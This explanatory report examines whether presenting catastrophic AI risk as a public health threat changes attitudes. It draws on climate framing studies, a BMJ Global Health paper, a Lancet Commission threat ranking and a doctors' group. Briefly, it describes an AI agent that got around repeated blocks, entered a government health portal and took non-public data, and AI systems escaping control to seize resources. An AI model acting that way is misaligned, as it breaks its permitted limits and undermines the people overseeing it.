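# Does presenting catastrophic AI risk as a public health issue change public and policy attitudes?

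## What does it mean to present a risk as a public health issue?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, whether through misuse or the system's own behaviour. Some doctors and medical journals have begun to describe it as a threat to health. Doctors earlier made similar arguments about nuclear weapons, tobacco, firearms and climate change, hoping to persuade people whom other arguments had not and to involve institutions that had not taken part. Researchers have studied several of those campaigns, especially on climate change, and their findings may indicate how a health argument would affect attitudes to AI risk.

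A health frame presents an issue mainly through its effects on human health and the health gains from acting on it. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) applies two arguments for health frames to environmental damage: everyone values health, and illness is close and concrete, whereas changes to the planet are abstract. This systematic review covers 54 studies of written messages, 37 of them from the United States.

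Suppose, for example, that an AI model could help a small group make a dangerous virus. A security message would focus on the group, its motives and how the state could stop it. A public health message would focus on the outbreak, including who falls ill, how quickly hospitals fill, and which controls and vaccines would have prevented it. Both messages could be accurate descriptions of the same event.

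### Emphasis, facts and messengers

Chan and colleagues use "framing" to mean emphasising some aspects of an issue to shape opinion about it. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a fuller account, which appears on Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* page. In his account, a writer frames a situation by selecting some aspects of it and making them stand out, which promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Scholars have never agreed on one definition. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) note in *The Psychology of Framing* that some use "frame" for a structure of knowledge in the mind and others for a feature of language. The second sense is more useful here because campaigners can choose the words of a message but can't control what readers already know.

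Emphasis is easy to confuse with new information and with trust in the source, both of which can also change people's minds. Suppose a leaflet in favour of closing a coal plant has a headline saying that the smoke kills forty people a year in the town. If residents already knew the figure, and the headline of an earlier version was about damage to local forests, then only the emphasis has changed. If they did not know it, the leaflet has taught them a fact, and they may have changed their minds because of that fact. And if a local lung specialist signed the leaflet, some readers may have been persuaded because they trust doctors.

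Most real health messages do all three at once. The overlap is hard to avoid even in a careful study, because a message that stresses health usually has to include health information that is new to readers. Chan and colleagues note that growing numbers of people see climate change as a health threat but very few can list specific effects, so a paragraph on heatstroke or asthma gives many of them new information. Flusberg and colleagues go further and treat framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

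Which of the three persuaded people matters mainly to someone who wants to apply the result to another issue, rather than just close the coal plant. Facts about smoke have no bearing on AI, and trust in doctors might not extend to a subject in which they have no special training. If the emphasis on health was itself persuasive, there is more reason to expect a similar effect on other issues.

A health message has several parts that can vary separately. It identifies the people harmed, such as children, patients or a whole population, whereas another message might describe harm to ecosystems or the state. It gives a cause and a means of prevention. Someone delivers it, and it states or implies that a particular institution should act. An editor can replace a doctor's name with an engineer's without changing the rest of the text, or describe a disease at length without mentioning a remedy.

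Researchers have used the label "health frame" for quite different combinations of messages. Of the 30 climate change studies in the review, six used messages about the damage to health, nine about the health benefits of climate solutions, and 15 used both. The messages ranged from 14 to 1,200 words. Two experiments on "the health frame" may therefore have little in common, and the failure of one is weak evidence against the other.

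### The public health approach

A health frame is a way of talking about a problem, but people who call something a public health issue often also mean a way of working on it. Ranney, an emergency physician and dean of the Yale School of Public Health, describes this approach as a repeating cycle of four steps in *The Gun Violence Epidemic*, written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023. Ranney was asking Congress for money to apply the cycle to firearms.

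The first step is to measure how many people the harm kills or injures, which groups suffer most, and whether the numbers are rising. The second is to find risk factors, which make injury or death more likely, and protective factors, which make it less likely. Researchers then design and test interventions that act on those factors. In the last step, agencies spread the interventions that worked to other places and larger populations.

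Ranney's model case is car crashes. The United States collected data on crashes and created the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Researchers identified drunk driving as a risk factor and seatbelts as protective, and tested child seats, speed limits and education campaigns. Governments then expanded the measures that worked. Crash deaths per person have fallen by more than 70% since the 1970s. Ranney calls the public health approach the foundation of that success but acknowledges that engineers and police contributed. The fall in deaths alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

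The approach also includes an attitude that public health workers call harm reduction. They try to make injury and illness rarer or milder, and they consider any reduction worthwhile, even where nobody can remove the cause. Road safety work, for example, aims to reduce injuries while cars stay on the road.

A public health approach differs most from a criminal justice approach when a death has no culprit. According to Ranney, suicides made up 54% of US gun deaths in 2021. The police have nobody to arrest for these deaths, but a public health worker can still ask how a person in despair got access to a gun and whether a doctor could have raised the subject beforehand. A security approach focuses on who intends harm and how the state can detect, deter or defeat them. Its evidence is often kept secret, whereas public health depends on open counts of cases. An environmental approach measures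 damage to nature, so a poisoned river is a problem even if nobody drinks from it.

Public health language and public health methods do not always go together. The highway safety agency in Ranney's best example belongs to the Department of Transportation, not to a health department. Conversely, a doctor can use a health frame, warning of mass death from AI, and then ask for a security remedy, such as export controls on computer chips. Catastrophic AI risk also fits poorly with the first step of the cycle, measurement, which requires harm that has happened often enough to count. Anyone applying the approach to this risk has to draw on the branches of public health that prepare for rare disasters, such as pandemic planning.

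### Four outcomes

Whether a message worked depends on which of at least four outcomes is meant. Concern is how serious or worrying people think a problem is. Policy support is their stated approval of a law or government action. Behaviour is what they do, such as giving money, writing to a legislator or changing a habit. Institutional ownership is which agency, ministry or international body has the mandate, money and legal power to deal with the problem, and is the only one of the four that does not describe the audience.

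A message can change one of these without changing the next. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports a trial, with 10,527 participants, of messages about scientists' agreement on human-caused climate change, rather than about public health. It gives the differences between groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. The standard message reduced misperceptions by 0.47 standard deviations, a substantial amount. It raised worry by only 0.05, with a margin of error that included zero, and had no direct effect on support for public action. An advocate could therefore present the message as a success or a failure by quoting only one of these results.

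Turning a change in opinion into a change in institutions is even harder. Ranney's testimony gives the example of firearms. From 1996, US law forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, to use its funds to promote gun control, and until 2020 Congress appropriated nothing for research on preventing firearm injuries. Many doctors called gun deaths an epidemic during those years, but the CDC had no budget to study them. How issues move from one institution to another is a separate subject, with its own theory and mostly historical evidence.

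### What a survey experiment measures

Researchers usually study concern and policy support with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different messages and then compare their answers. Random assignment should make the groups similar at the start, so a difference in their answers suggests that the messages caused it. Researchers often ask about behaviour in the same surveys, but they usually record only what people say they intend to do.

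The measured effect of a health message depends on what it is compared with. Suppose researchers divide a sample into three groups and ask each whether it supports a law to limit pollution. The first group, the no-message control, reads nothing on the issue, and 60% support the law. The second reads about damage to forests and rivers, and 65% support it. The third reads about asthma and heart disease, and 67% support it. The health message raised support by 7 percentage points compared with the control, but by only 2 points compared with the environmental message, which is a rival frame (a message on the same issue with a different emphasis). Most of the 7-point increase therefore came from telling people anything at all about the problem.

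Both numbers are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. The 7-point difference helps someone decide whether to run a campaign, while the 2-point difference helps someone already committed to one decide whether to emphasize health or the environment. The 2-point difference can be attributed to the health emphasis only if the texts match in length, quality, number of new facts and messenger. It also depends on the message used for comparison. If a clumsy economic message lowered support from 60% to 57%, a health message that left support at 60% would appear 3 points better despite having no effect.

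Published studies differ in what they compare a health message with. In the review by Chan and colleagues, health messages increased support for policies on environmental issues in four of five studies that compared them with no message, and in six of ten that compared them with an environmental message.

Small gaps are also hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between 65% and 67% is about 4 points either way, so the invented study could easily have found no gap or one in the wrong direction. A simple two-group comparison needs almost 9,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points at the usual statistical threshold, compared with about 740 per group for the 7-point gap. Of the 54 studies in the review, 33 had between 101 and 1,000 participants in total. When a study of that size finds "no difference" between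 a health frame and a rival, it has ruled out a large advantage for the health frame but provides little evidence about whether there is a small one.

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined the results of 138 political framing experiments in a meta-analysis, *Real, but Limited*. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects in the more realistic experiments where people met competing frames. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium. On a yes-or-no question with support near 60%, one standard deviation is about 49 percentage points, so the invented 7-point effect is 0.14 standard deviations and the 2-point effect is 0.04, both below the threshold for a small effect.

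That makes the meta-analysis seem more encouraging for health frames than it should. Many framing experiments compare two messages that push opinion in opposite directions, such as describing a rally as free speech or as a danger to public order, so the difference between the groups combines both effects. A health message and an environmental message about pollution push opinion in the same direction, so the difference between their effects should be smaller.

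A newer and stricter study also found modest effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 people in the United States. The journal had accepted the study's plan in advance, which greatly reduces the incentive to publish only successes. Six of the ten messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. If a whole message using a well-known strategy has effects this small, a change of emphasis within a message will probably shift attitudes by a point or two.

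Outside experiments, even a sustained change of emphasis can fail to change attitudes. *The Impact of Media Framing in Complex Information Environments* (2025) examines a change at *Bild*, the largest German tabloid, which increased its emphasis on crime in its immigration coverage by 42%. Large surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly showed no effect on attitudes to immigration, and the estimate was precise enough to make a sizeable effect unlikely. Readers of *Bild* had other sources of news and, quite possibly, settled views on immigration, whereas people in a survey experiment typically read one message and answer questions about it within minutes.

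## Who has described catastrophic AI risk as a health threat?

The best-known warning about catastrophic AI risk mentions pandemics but makes no argument about health. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* notes that the signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

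The signatories mentioned pandemics in that sentence to show how important they considered AI risk. Governments already plan and pay for protection against pandemics, and the signatories wanted AI to get similar attention. But the sentence doesn't cover who would fall ill, from what, or how a health service could help, so a reader could agree with it and still think of AI as a matter for engineers or the army.

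### The BMJ Global Health paper

Doctors and public health researchers made a fuller case in the same year in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues, 2023), published in BMJ Global Health. Two of the five authors belonged to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, founded in 1980.

They treated narrow AI, which does particular tasks, separately from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could in theory learn the full range of human tasks. They argued that narrow AI could harm health through its effects on what public health researchers call determinants of health, conditions such as work, income and political stability that affect how long and how well people live. They described three groups of threats, which BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* (2023) lists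 with examples.

One threat is the use of AI to control and manipulate people. AI can sort enormous collections of personal data, and political operators can use the results to influence voters. The authors cited elections in Kenya, the United States and France between 2013 and 2017. They feared that convincing fake images would also destroy trust and provoke conflict, which harms health. Governments can use the same tools for surveillance, and the authors counted at least 75 countries besides China that were expanding such systems. Another threat is weapons that find and attack people without human supervision, which manufacturers could produce cheaply enough to kill "at an industrial scale". The last is unemployment, which tends to go with worse health. Estimates of the jobs at risk over the following decade ranged from tens to hundreds of millions.

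These links to health vary in strength. Weapons kill people directly. Researchers have long known that unemployment is associated with illness, although the number of jobs AI would eliminate was a guess. A fake video affects health much less directly, since it has to damage trust, the distrust has to lead to conflict, and the conflict has to hurt people.

The authors dropped this kind of reasoning when they discussed self-improving AGI. They warned that machines far more intelligent than people might harm or subjugate them, deliberately or not, especially once connected to vehicles, robots and weapons. Such a threat would not harm health through jobs or income, and medical training gives doctors no special insight into how likely it is. The authors instead relied on the precautionary principle from public health, the rule that people should guard against a grave harm before they have proof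 of it. Axios (2023) reported in *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* that they also compared the danger to that of nuclear weapons in the 1980s.

The doctors called for regulation, including bans on some types of AI. Until regulation was in place, they wanted "a moratorium on the development of self-improving artificial general intelligence" (The Irish Times, 2023, *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division*). In the headline of its press release, the journal's publisher described the request more broadly, as a halt to AI research and development. Someone who read only that headline could have thought the doctors wanted to stop work on AI for reading X-rays.

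The paper, which BMJ Group classed as analysis and opinion, contains no estimate of how many people AI might kill. A few similar articles followed. In *Global health in the age of AI*, Faerron Guzmán (2024) urged people who work in global health to take part in AI's development because of its existential risks. Armitage (2025) complained in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* that AGI had received far less attention than the faults of existing systems, such as biased algorithms and unsafe medical recommendations.

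### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, convened by a leading medical journal, placed AI on the same list as smoking and high blood pressure. The commission had 37 members, according to *Nuclear war and the malicious use of artificial intelligence* (Mouzo, 2026). Its chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which estimates how much illness and death each disease causes. They presented the findings in Berlin on 11 October. The World Health Summit's description of the session, *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, lists the malicious use of AI first among the threats.

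The Commission measured threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death, so a death that takes away 30 healthy years counts as 30 DALYs. The Commission defined a major threat as one that would cause at least a billion DALYs between now and 2100, about as many as two COVID-19 pandemics.

The Commission's list has 17 threats. It gave two of them, the malicious use of AI and nuclear war followed by famine, a special status because they could cause human extinction. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the other 15. They include medical problems, such as obesity, antimicrobial resistance, poor mental health and naturally occurring pandemics, and social conditions, such as income inequality, low educational attainment and the collapse of international aid for health.

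Journalists differed on which threats had to meet the billion-DALY entry requirement. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, applied it to all 17, whereas Dockrill applied it only to the 15. Kanem said at the launch that each of the 17 "is measured in billions of DALYs", but neither journalist gives a figure for AI.

The Commission's usual method shows why such a figure is hard to produce. For obesity, the Commission modelled the best and worst plausible futures and counted the difference between them, 23.1 billion DALYs, as the loss that policy could still prevent. Both futures are fairly ordinary, but for AI the worst future is the death of everyone, so the difference would be enormous whether the chance of extinction was one in ten or one in a million. A useful estimate therefore has to include a probability, and there is no historical record to calculate one from.

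The Commission instead used forecasts, which Anderson traces to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events) and 80 subject experts estimated the odds of various catastrophes by 2100. The superforecasters put the chance of AI-driven human extinction at 0.4%, and the AI specialists put it at 3%.

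### How a small probability becomes a large health threat

A rough calculation, not the Commission's own, converts those percentages into DALYs. About 8 billion people are alive, and if they have 40 years left on average, extinction would mean losing 320 billion years of life. That exceeds the 246 billion DALYs the Commission expects from all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100. Multiplying 320 billion by the chance of extinction gives the expected loss.

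| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Where the percentage comes from | Expected loss in DALYs | Equivalent in COVID-19 pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | The chance at which AI just reaches the bar | 1 billion | 2 |
| 0.4% | Superforecasters | 1.3 billion | 2.6 |
| 3% | AI specialists | 9.6 billion | 19 |
| 7.2% | The chance at which AI equals obesity | 23.1 billion | 46 |

By this calculation, AI meets the threshold on either forecast, but only just on the superforecasters' figure. If policy could remove only half of their 0.4% risk, the preventable loss would be about 640 million DALYs, which is below the threshold. On the specialists' figure, removing about a tenth of the risk would be enough, so the result depends mostly on which group's forecast is right.

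The calculation also explains why the Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could in theory kill everyone too. A cause of extinction meets the threshold of a billion DALYs only if its probability is at least roughly one in 320, and the Commission judged both far too unlikely this century.

The total would be higher if it included catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone, or the lives of people who would otherwise have been born later. DALYs do not count those future lives, which many philosophers regard as the greatest loss in an extinction.

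### Objections to the forecasts

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than seven, and nobody can yet check either. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered soon enough for researchers to score. That record is a reason to take them seriously, but it doesn't show that they are good at judging an unprecedented event up to 78 years ahead. The AI specialists know more about the technology, but people who already fear a technology may be more likely to study its dangers.

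The forecasts also date from 2022. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and some people who work on it now give much higher numbers. Anderson cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In the calculation above, that would be at least 32 billion DALYs, more than obesity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. A journalist selected these individual opinions, so they are poor evidence of what specialists in general believe, but they show how far AI's ranking could move if the Commission used different forecasters.

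Numbers like these can change when writers repeat them. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, puts the forecasters' collective estimate of extinction at 10%, which matches neither of the two figures Anderson takes from the report.

An expected loss may also mislead people about the kind of danger involved. Obesity is already shortening lives, and its burden will be spread over many years. A 0.4% chance of extinction means that AI kills everyone in four of 1,000 possible futures and does not cause extinction in the rest. The world does not go through the equivalent of 2.6 COVID-19 pandemics in any of them. A health minister comparing the two threats in DALYs would learn their average size, but not that obesity calls for treating patients while extinction calls for preventing a single event.

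The Commission conceded some of this. Cribb reports that its members called their conclusion about the risk from AI and nuclear war "tenuous". They also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in living things, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. AI differs partly because powerful systems are already in use and partly because a forecasting tournament had produced percentage estimates of the danger from AI, although nobody has yet built an AI able to kill everyone either.

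Kanem defended the breadth of the list, saying that the definition of a threat was "deliberately inclusive" and covered the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change, which is why the list includes both obesity and nuclear war. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes a statement that bases the case on the scale of harm, saying that malicious use of AI and nuclear war are both unlikely but that either "would inflict an apocalypse on humanity".

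Neither defence makes the percentages more reliable, but leaving AI out would also have required a judgement about probability. On the rough calculation, the Commission would have had to assume a chance of extinction below about 0.3%, lower than even the more sceptical group of forecasters estimated. That seems a good reason to include AI, but a weak reason to give it an exact place in the ranking.

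### Malicious use and loss of control

The Commission's analysis of the AI threat covers more than the criminal or hostile state that its label for the threat suggests. In a passage that Cribb quotes, the Commission calls "loss of control" the "final pathway" and describes AI systems that pursue their own goals and gain access to money, infrastructure or physical tools. Cribb's summary of the other pathways includes engineered plagues and the deliberate destruction of financial systems, but also AI errors that spread through medicine and food supplies without anyone intending harm.

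The headlines in Common Dreams and El País referred to malicious use of AI, which leaves out what may be the most important case. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of human extinction, identifies loss of control of AGI as the AI scenario most directly linked to that outcome. The forecasts, as Anderson describes them, were likewise for extinction caused by AI in general, not only by people misusing it. Someone who read only the headlines would have learned that AI could be a deadly weapon and might reasonably have concluded that it should be kept away from the wrong people, which would do little about a system that its own developers cannot control.

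The Commission's remedies would also help more with some AI dangers than others. Dockrill reports that the Commission asked governments to build health systems ready for major threats, invest far more in innovation, and create a permanent monitor to track the threats. Well-prepared hospitals and rapid vaccine production would save lives if someone used AI to make a virus. If an AI system took over a power grid, it is hard to see what hospitals could do beyond treating the injured.

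### Physicians for AI Safety

Three doctors founded Physicians for AI Safety in September 2026: Richard Armitage, the British general practitioner who wrote the 2025 article on AGI; Esha Khurana, a psychiatrist in Pittsburgh; and Erik Jentzen, a German doctor working in Basel. They explain their aims in *Physicians for AI Safety* (Armitage, 2026). Doctors and medical students in any country can sign the group's one-sentence statement, which asks the world to make "preventing severe harm from AI" a priority, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war.

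This statement is almost identical to the Center for AI Safety's, but it says "severe harm" instead of "extinction". The change allows both doctors who worry about chatbots giving bad medical advice and those who fear the end of humanity to sign. The founders kept it short so that nobody would have to endorse a particular forecast or policy. A long list of signatures would therefore show that many doctors are worried, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is or which laws they want.

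Like the sentence it resembles, the statement contains no argument about health. It is medical only in that it comes from doctors. If it persuaded the public, trust in doctors would be a more likely explanation than any emphasis on illness.

Armitage and the other founders make their health argument in an article that opens with a recent incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching public medical spending in Australia. It got around repeated blocks, entered a government portal for Medicare statistics, retrieved non-public information and wrote files to the server. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. The founders argue that the same behaviour in a prescribing system or a patient monitor would put patients directly at risk.

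The incident is better evidence about the control of AI systems than about harm to health. The agent is not believed to have reached any personal information, and the founders report no patient injuries. But the incident shows that an AI system can get past the barriers around a government health service without being told to, and that its developer can take weeks to notice. The harm an agent could do in a hospital's systems depends on what those systems let it change, and a breach of a statistics portal provides little evidence about that.

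The rest of their case overlaps with the BMJ Global Health paper, including unemployment, autonomous weapons and loss of control. They add the harms of chatbots used for companionship, including dependency and self-harm, and give more attention to biological weapons. Their demands are milder than a moratorium on AGI. They oppose deploying advanced AI without proven safeguards and want independent testing, openness about safety incidents and effective regulation. They cite as precedents the physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons and a joint editorial on climate change that more than 200 health journals published in 2021.

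The article gives no number of signatories, so it is unclear how much of the profession agrees. In *Physicians For AI Safety*, a post on an Iowa political blog, Deaton (2026) claims, apparently mistakenly, that six prominent physician organisations joined the group in making its statement. The founders call their initiative independent and mention no partner organisations. Deaton's post opens with a dispute over AI in medical practice, and six organisations did issue a joint statement on that subject at almost the same time.

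That dispute began on 29 September, when the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports that the American Medical Association and five specialty societies replied the next day. One signatory, the American College of Physicians, has a copy on its website dated 1 October, *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The six groups objected that such claims belittle doctors' expertise and could weaken patients' trust, and they asked for care in how developers build and use medical AI tools. The passages Littrell quotes do not mention pandemics, nuclear war or human extinction.

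## Does a health frame raise concern about climate change and support for climate policy?

Researchers have tested health frames on climate change more than on any other issue. Together, their experiments suggest that a health message raises support for climate policy by a few percentage points compared with no message. Its advantage over an ordinary environmental message is smaller and less certain. Researchers have studied the effect on concern less thoroughly.

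The systematic review by Chan and colleagues is the most complete survey of these experiments. It covers 54 studies, 44 of them randomised trials. The reviewers checked each trial against five quality criteria. Only eight trials met three or more, and none met all five.

Some of those low marks reflect poor reporting rather than poor research. Many of the trials were online surveys, in which software normally assigns the messages at random, but the researchers rarely said so. More worryingly, for about 45% of the trials, the researchers didn't report whether they had checked that participants paid attention. A message has no effect on someone who clicks past it, so a trial with many inattentive participants can make an effective message look useless.

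### What a count of studies can and cannot show

Health messages produced more support for climate policy than environmental messages did in six of the review's ten comparisons of the two, and the other four found no difference. Health messages also produced more support than economic messages, such as those about jobs and investment, in all four comparisons of those two.

This kind of tally, known as vote counting, gives every study equal weight, regardless of its effect size or number of participants. The 54 studies in the review ranged from 16 participants to 102,556, and the largest had more than half of all participants. A study counted as finding "more support" may also have found only a small increase. Four studies found more support after a health message than after an unrelated message or none, and Buchanan and colleagues, who ran one of them, called the improvement "marginal gains"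 in their title.

Effects of very different sizes could lead six out of ten studies to report an increase. Suppose a health message raises support from 60% to 65% in every study, and each study has 1,000 people per group. About six in ten studies would report an increase, and chance variation would hide the effect in the rest. With 250 people per group, a true rise of 10 points would produce the same result. A message that works very well in some places and not at all in others could also produce it.

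Chan and colleagues did not calculate an average effect because the studies differed too much in their messages, questions and methods. In *Communication research to improve engagement with climate change and human health*, Campbell, Uppalapati and colleagues (2023) had already concluded that there was too little research for a meta-analysis.

Published studies may also overstate the effect of health frames, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, and Chan and colleagues left out unpublished work. There is some evidence of this problem in the wider research on climate communication. Before their large test of popular climate messages, Voelkel and colleagues tried to replicate three highly cited strategies in five studies with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that the strategies persuaded people.

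### Concern about climate change

The results for concern look better than those for policy support, but they come from fewer studies. Concern is usually measured as perceived threat, which covers how likely and how severe people think a harm is, and whether they think it will affect them or future generations. Four randomised trials in the review compared perceived threat between groups, and in all four it was higher among people who had received a health message.

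Three of those four trials were about air pollution. In one, researchers sent pregnant women daily messages about the dangers of dirty air and how to avoid them. Most people already think of air pollution as a health hazard, so these trials are weak evidence about the effect of linking health to an issue that people think of as environmental. Only two studies in the review measured worry, too few for the reviewers to draw a conclusion.

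Kotcher (2018), in *How Americans Respond to Information About Global Warming's Health Impacts*, reported a national survey experiment. According to Chan and colleagues, participants perceived a greater threat after reading about the health effects, but climate change did not become more important to them personally. Information about mental health was newer to them than information about extreme heat or air pollution, but they found it harder to understand and less relevant. The study was one of two in which people in poor health reacted more strongly than people in good health.

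The researchers measured the rise in perceived threat by comparing participants' answers before and after they read the message. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with another group, because people who answer the same question twice within minutes can guess what the researchers hope to see. But the message was also meant to inform. Kotcher starts from the principle that public health workers should tell people about the risks they face so that they can take part in decisions about them. By that standard, a message can succeed if it helps people understand a danger better, even if they still care more about other things.

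### Early studies and the question of hope

When Maibach, Nisbet and colleagues wrote *Reframing climate change as a public health issue* (2010), they knew of no earlier evidence on whether a health frame worked. In 2009 they interviewed 70 American adults, mostly visitors to the National Mall in Washington and shoppers at a mall in Maryland. Near the end of the interview, each person read a one-page essay on climate change and health and marked the parts they found clear or helpful and the parts they found confusing or unhelpful.

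The researchers recruited people from each of six groups known as Global Warming's Six Americas. The groups range from the Alarmed, who are convinced of the problem and want to act on it, through the Concerned, the Cautious, the Disengaged and the Doubtful, to the Dismissive, who deny that the problem exists. The essay could score from 18, if a reader marked every sentence green, to −18, if a reader marked every sentence pink. The Alarmed gave it 9.27 on average and the Dismissive −4.64.

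Only the Alarmed and the Concerned, the two groups that least needed persuading, had a clearly positive response. The evidence was mixed for the Cautious and the Disengaged. All six groups agreed with a sentence in the opening that called good health "a great blessing", but a person can agree with that without believing that climate change threatens anyone's health.

Everyone in the study read the same essay, so the results can't show whether people liked the emphasis on health or just a short, clear text. Participants marked in pen whether sentences were helpful, which doesn't measure whether they became more worried about climate change or changed their minds about climate policy.

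In a December 2010 experiment, researchers gave each of 1,127 Americans one of three articles about climate change, which framed it as an environmental, public health or national security issue. The articles had the same structure and were each about 610 words long. Participants clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful, and separately on those that made them angry. The health article produced the most hope, followed by the environmental article and then the security article.

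The researchers concluded that a public health frame can inspire hope, but Chan and colleagues list the same experiment as showing no difference in hope between the health article and either of the others. Across the whole sample, the effect of the article on hope was only marginally significant, so a reviewer who applies the usual statistical threshold would record no difference. The researchers' claim depends more on particular groups. The health article gave the Cautious, the Disengaged and the Dismissive more hope than either alternative, whereas the environmental article gave the Concerned the most hope and the security article gave the Alarmed the most. These differences partly cancel out in the overall average.

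The group results justify further tests but not much confidence. The sample included 115 Disengaged people, fewer than 40 for each article. The content of the health article may also have mattered more than its theme. Of the people who read it, 57% responded hopefully to a passage about redesigning towns for walking, cycling and public transport. The passage described fewer traffic deaths and fitter residents as well as lower emissions, and many people would like safer streets whatever they think about climate change.

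### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with 1,664 Americans in total. Each participant read one text that gave a reason for climate policy: the conventional one of reducing the risks of climate change, or an alternative, which was economic benefits, stronger communities or better health. The researchers combined participants' answers into three scores, for policy support, intended behaviour and willingness to act as environmentally minded citizens.

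None of the alternative texts had a statistically significant effect on any of the scores. The health frame did no better than the usual argument, even among people sceptical about climate change. In the first experiment, some estimates for people who did not consider the problem serious were negative, but they were too uncertain to show that the texts lowered their scores.

Bernauer and McGrath argue that participants were "pre-treated", meaning they had already met so many claims about climate policy in everyday life that one more paragraph made little difference. They also point to influences that no message can change, such as ideology and income. They advise keeping climate risk as the main argument, because campaigners would otherwise divert limited money and public attention to arguments of unproven value.

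The result does not rule out a modest effect. Each text would have had only about 416 readers even if both experiments were pooled and participants were spread evenly over the four texts. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 0.14 standard deviations, or nearly 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so the experiments could easily have missed a 3-point advantage for the health text.

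Dasandi and colleagues (2022) reported a more encouraging result from 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. They showed people pairs of climate messages with different emphases and asked which made them more supportive of climate policy. According to Chan and colleagues, health messages did better than environmental, economic and migration messages.

Uppalapati, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health*, describe Dasandi and colleagues' result differently, saying that health and environmental messages both did better than economic and migration messages. Dasandi and colleagues' title, which refers to "health or environment framing", fits this account better. If it is right, the studies in the review that compare health with environmental messages split five to five rather than six to four.

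It would also remove much of the apparent conflict with Bernauer and McGrath, because the health message would have performed about as well as the conventional argument for climate policy in both experiments. The results would still differ on economic messages, which did worse than health in one experiment and no differently in the other.

The two designs could produce that disagreement even if people reacted to the messages in the same way. If everyone found a health message slightly more convincing than an economic one, everyone would pick it when made to choose between the two, but reading it might hardly change their opinion of a carbon tax. Dasandi and colleagues also had four and a half times as many participants. Because each participant compared the messages directly, differences in politics or background between groups could not obscure the result, as they can when each person reads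 a single text.

Choosing between messages also requires people to judge their own reactions. They probably know which message they like better, but not necessarily which one would change their mind. Prior exposure may matter too, since Bernauer and McGrath tested only Americans, and some of the arguments may have been less familiar elsewhere. Dasandi and colleagues' method can help an editor choose between two leaflets, but Bernauer and McGrath's is a better guide to how much a leaflet would change public opinion.

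### The trial behind the claim that support doubled

A much larger trial received wide coverage in 2026. The Climate Opinion Research Exchange (CORE), a British group that studies opinion on climate change, ran it for the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds health research. It took place in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa, which is valuable because much of the earlier evidence is American. AcademicJobs' *The Transformative Power of Climate-Health Messaging in South Africa* gives the sample as 30,041 adults. CORE randomly assigned them to one of 12 health messages, one of four other messages (about nature, future generations, jobs and the economy, or the cost of living), or no message.

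The press release, available as Carbon News' *Health-framed messages are twice as effective at shifting people's attitudes* (2026), states that health evidence increases public support for climate action "twice as often" as other messages do. It also quotes an adviser at Wellcome who calls health messages "twice as effective". News editors then turned this into a claim about the level of support. ThePrint's *Health vs. Heat* (2026) reported that a focus on health "doubles public support", and the headline of Mail & Guardian's *Study* (2026) was similar.

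According to AcademicJobs, a message about mothers' health raised the average number of climate policies that South Africans endorsed from 9.45 to 9.74 out of 12. That is an average increase of 2.4 percentage points per policy, within the range of 1 to 4 points that Voelkel and colleagues found for the successful messages in their American study. Support could not have doubled, because South Africans already endorsed 79% of the policies without the message.

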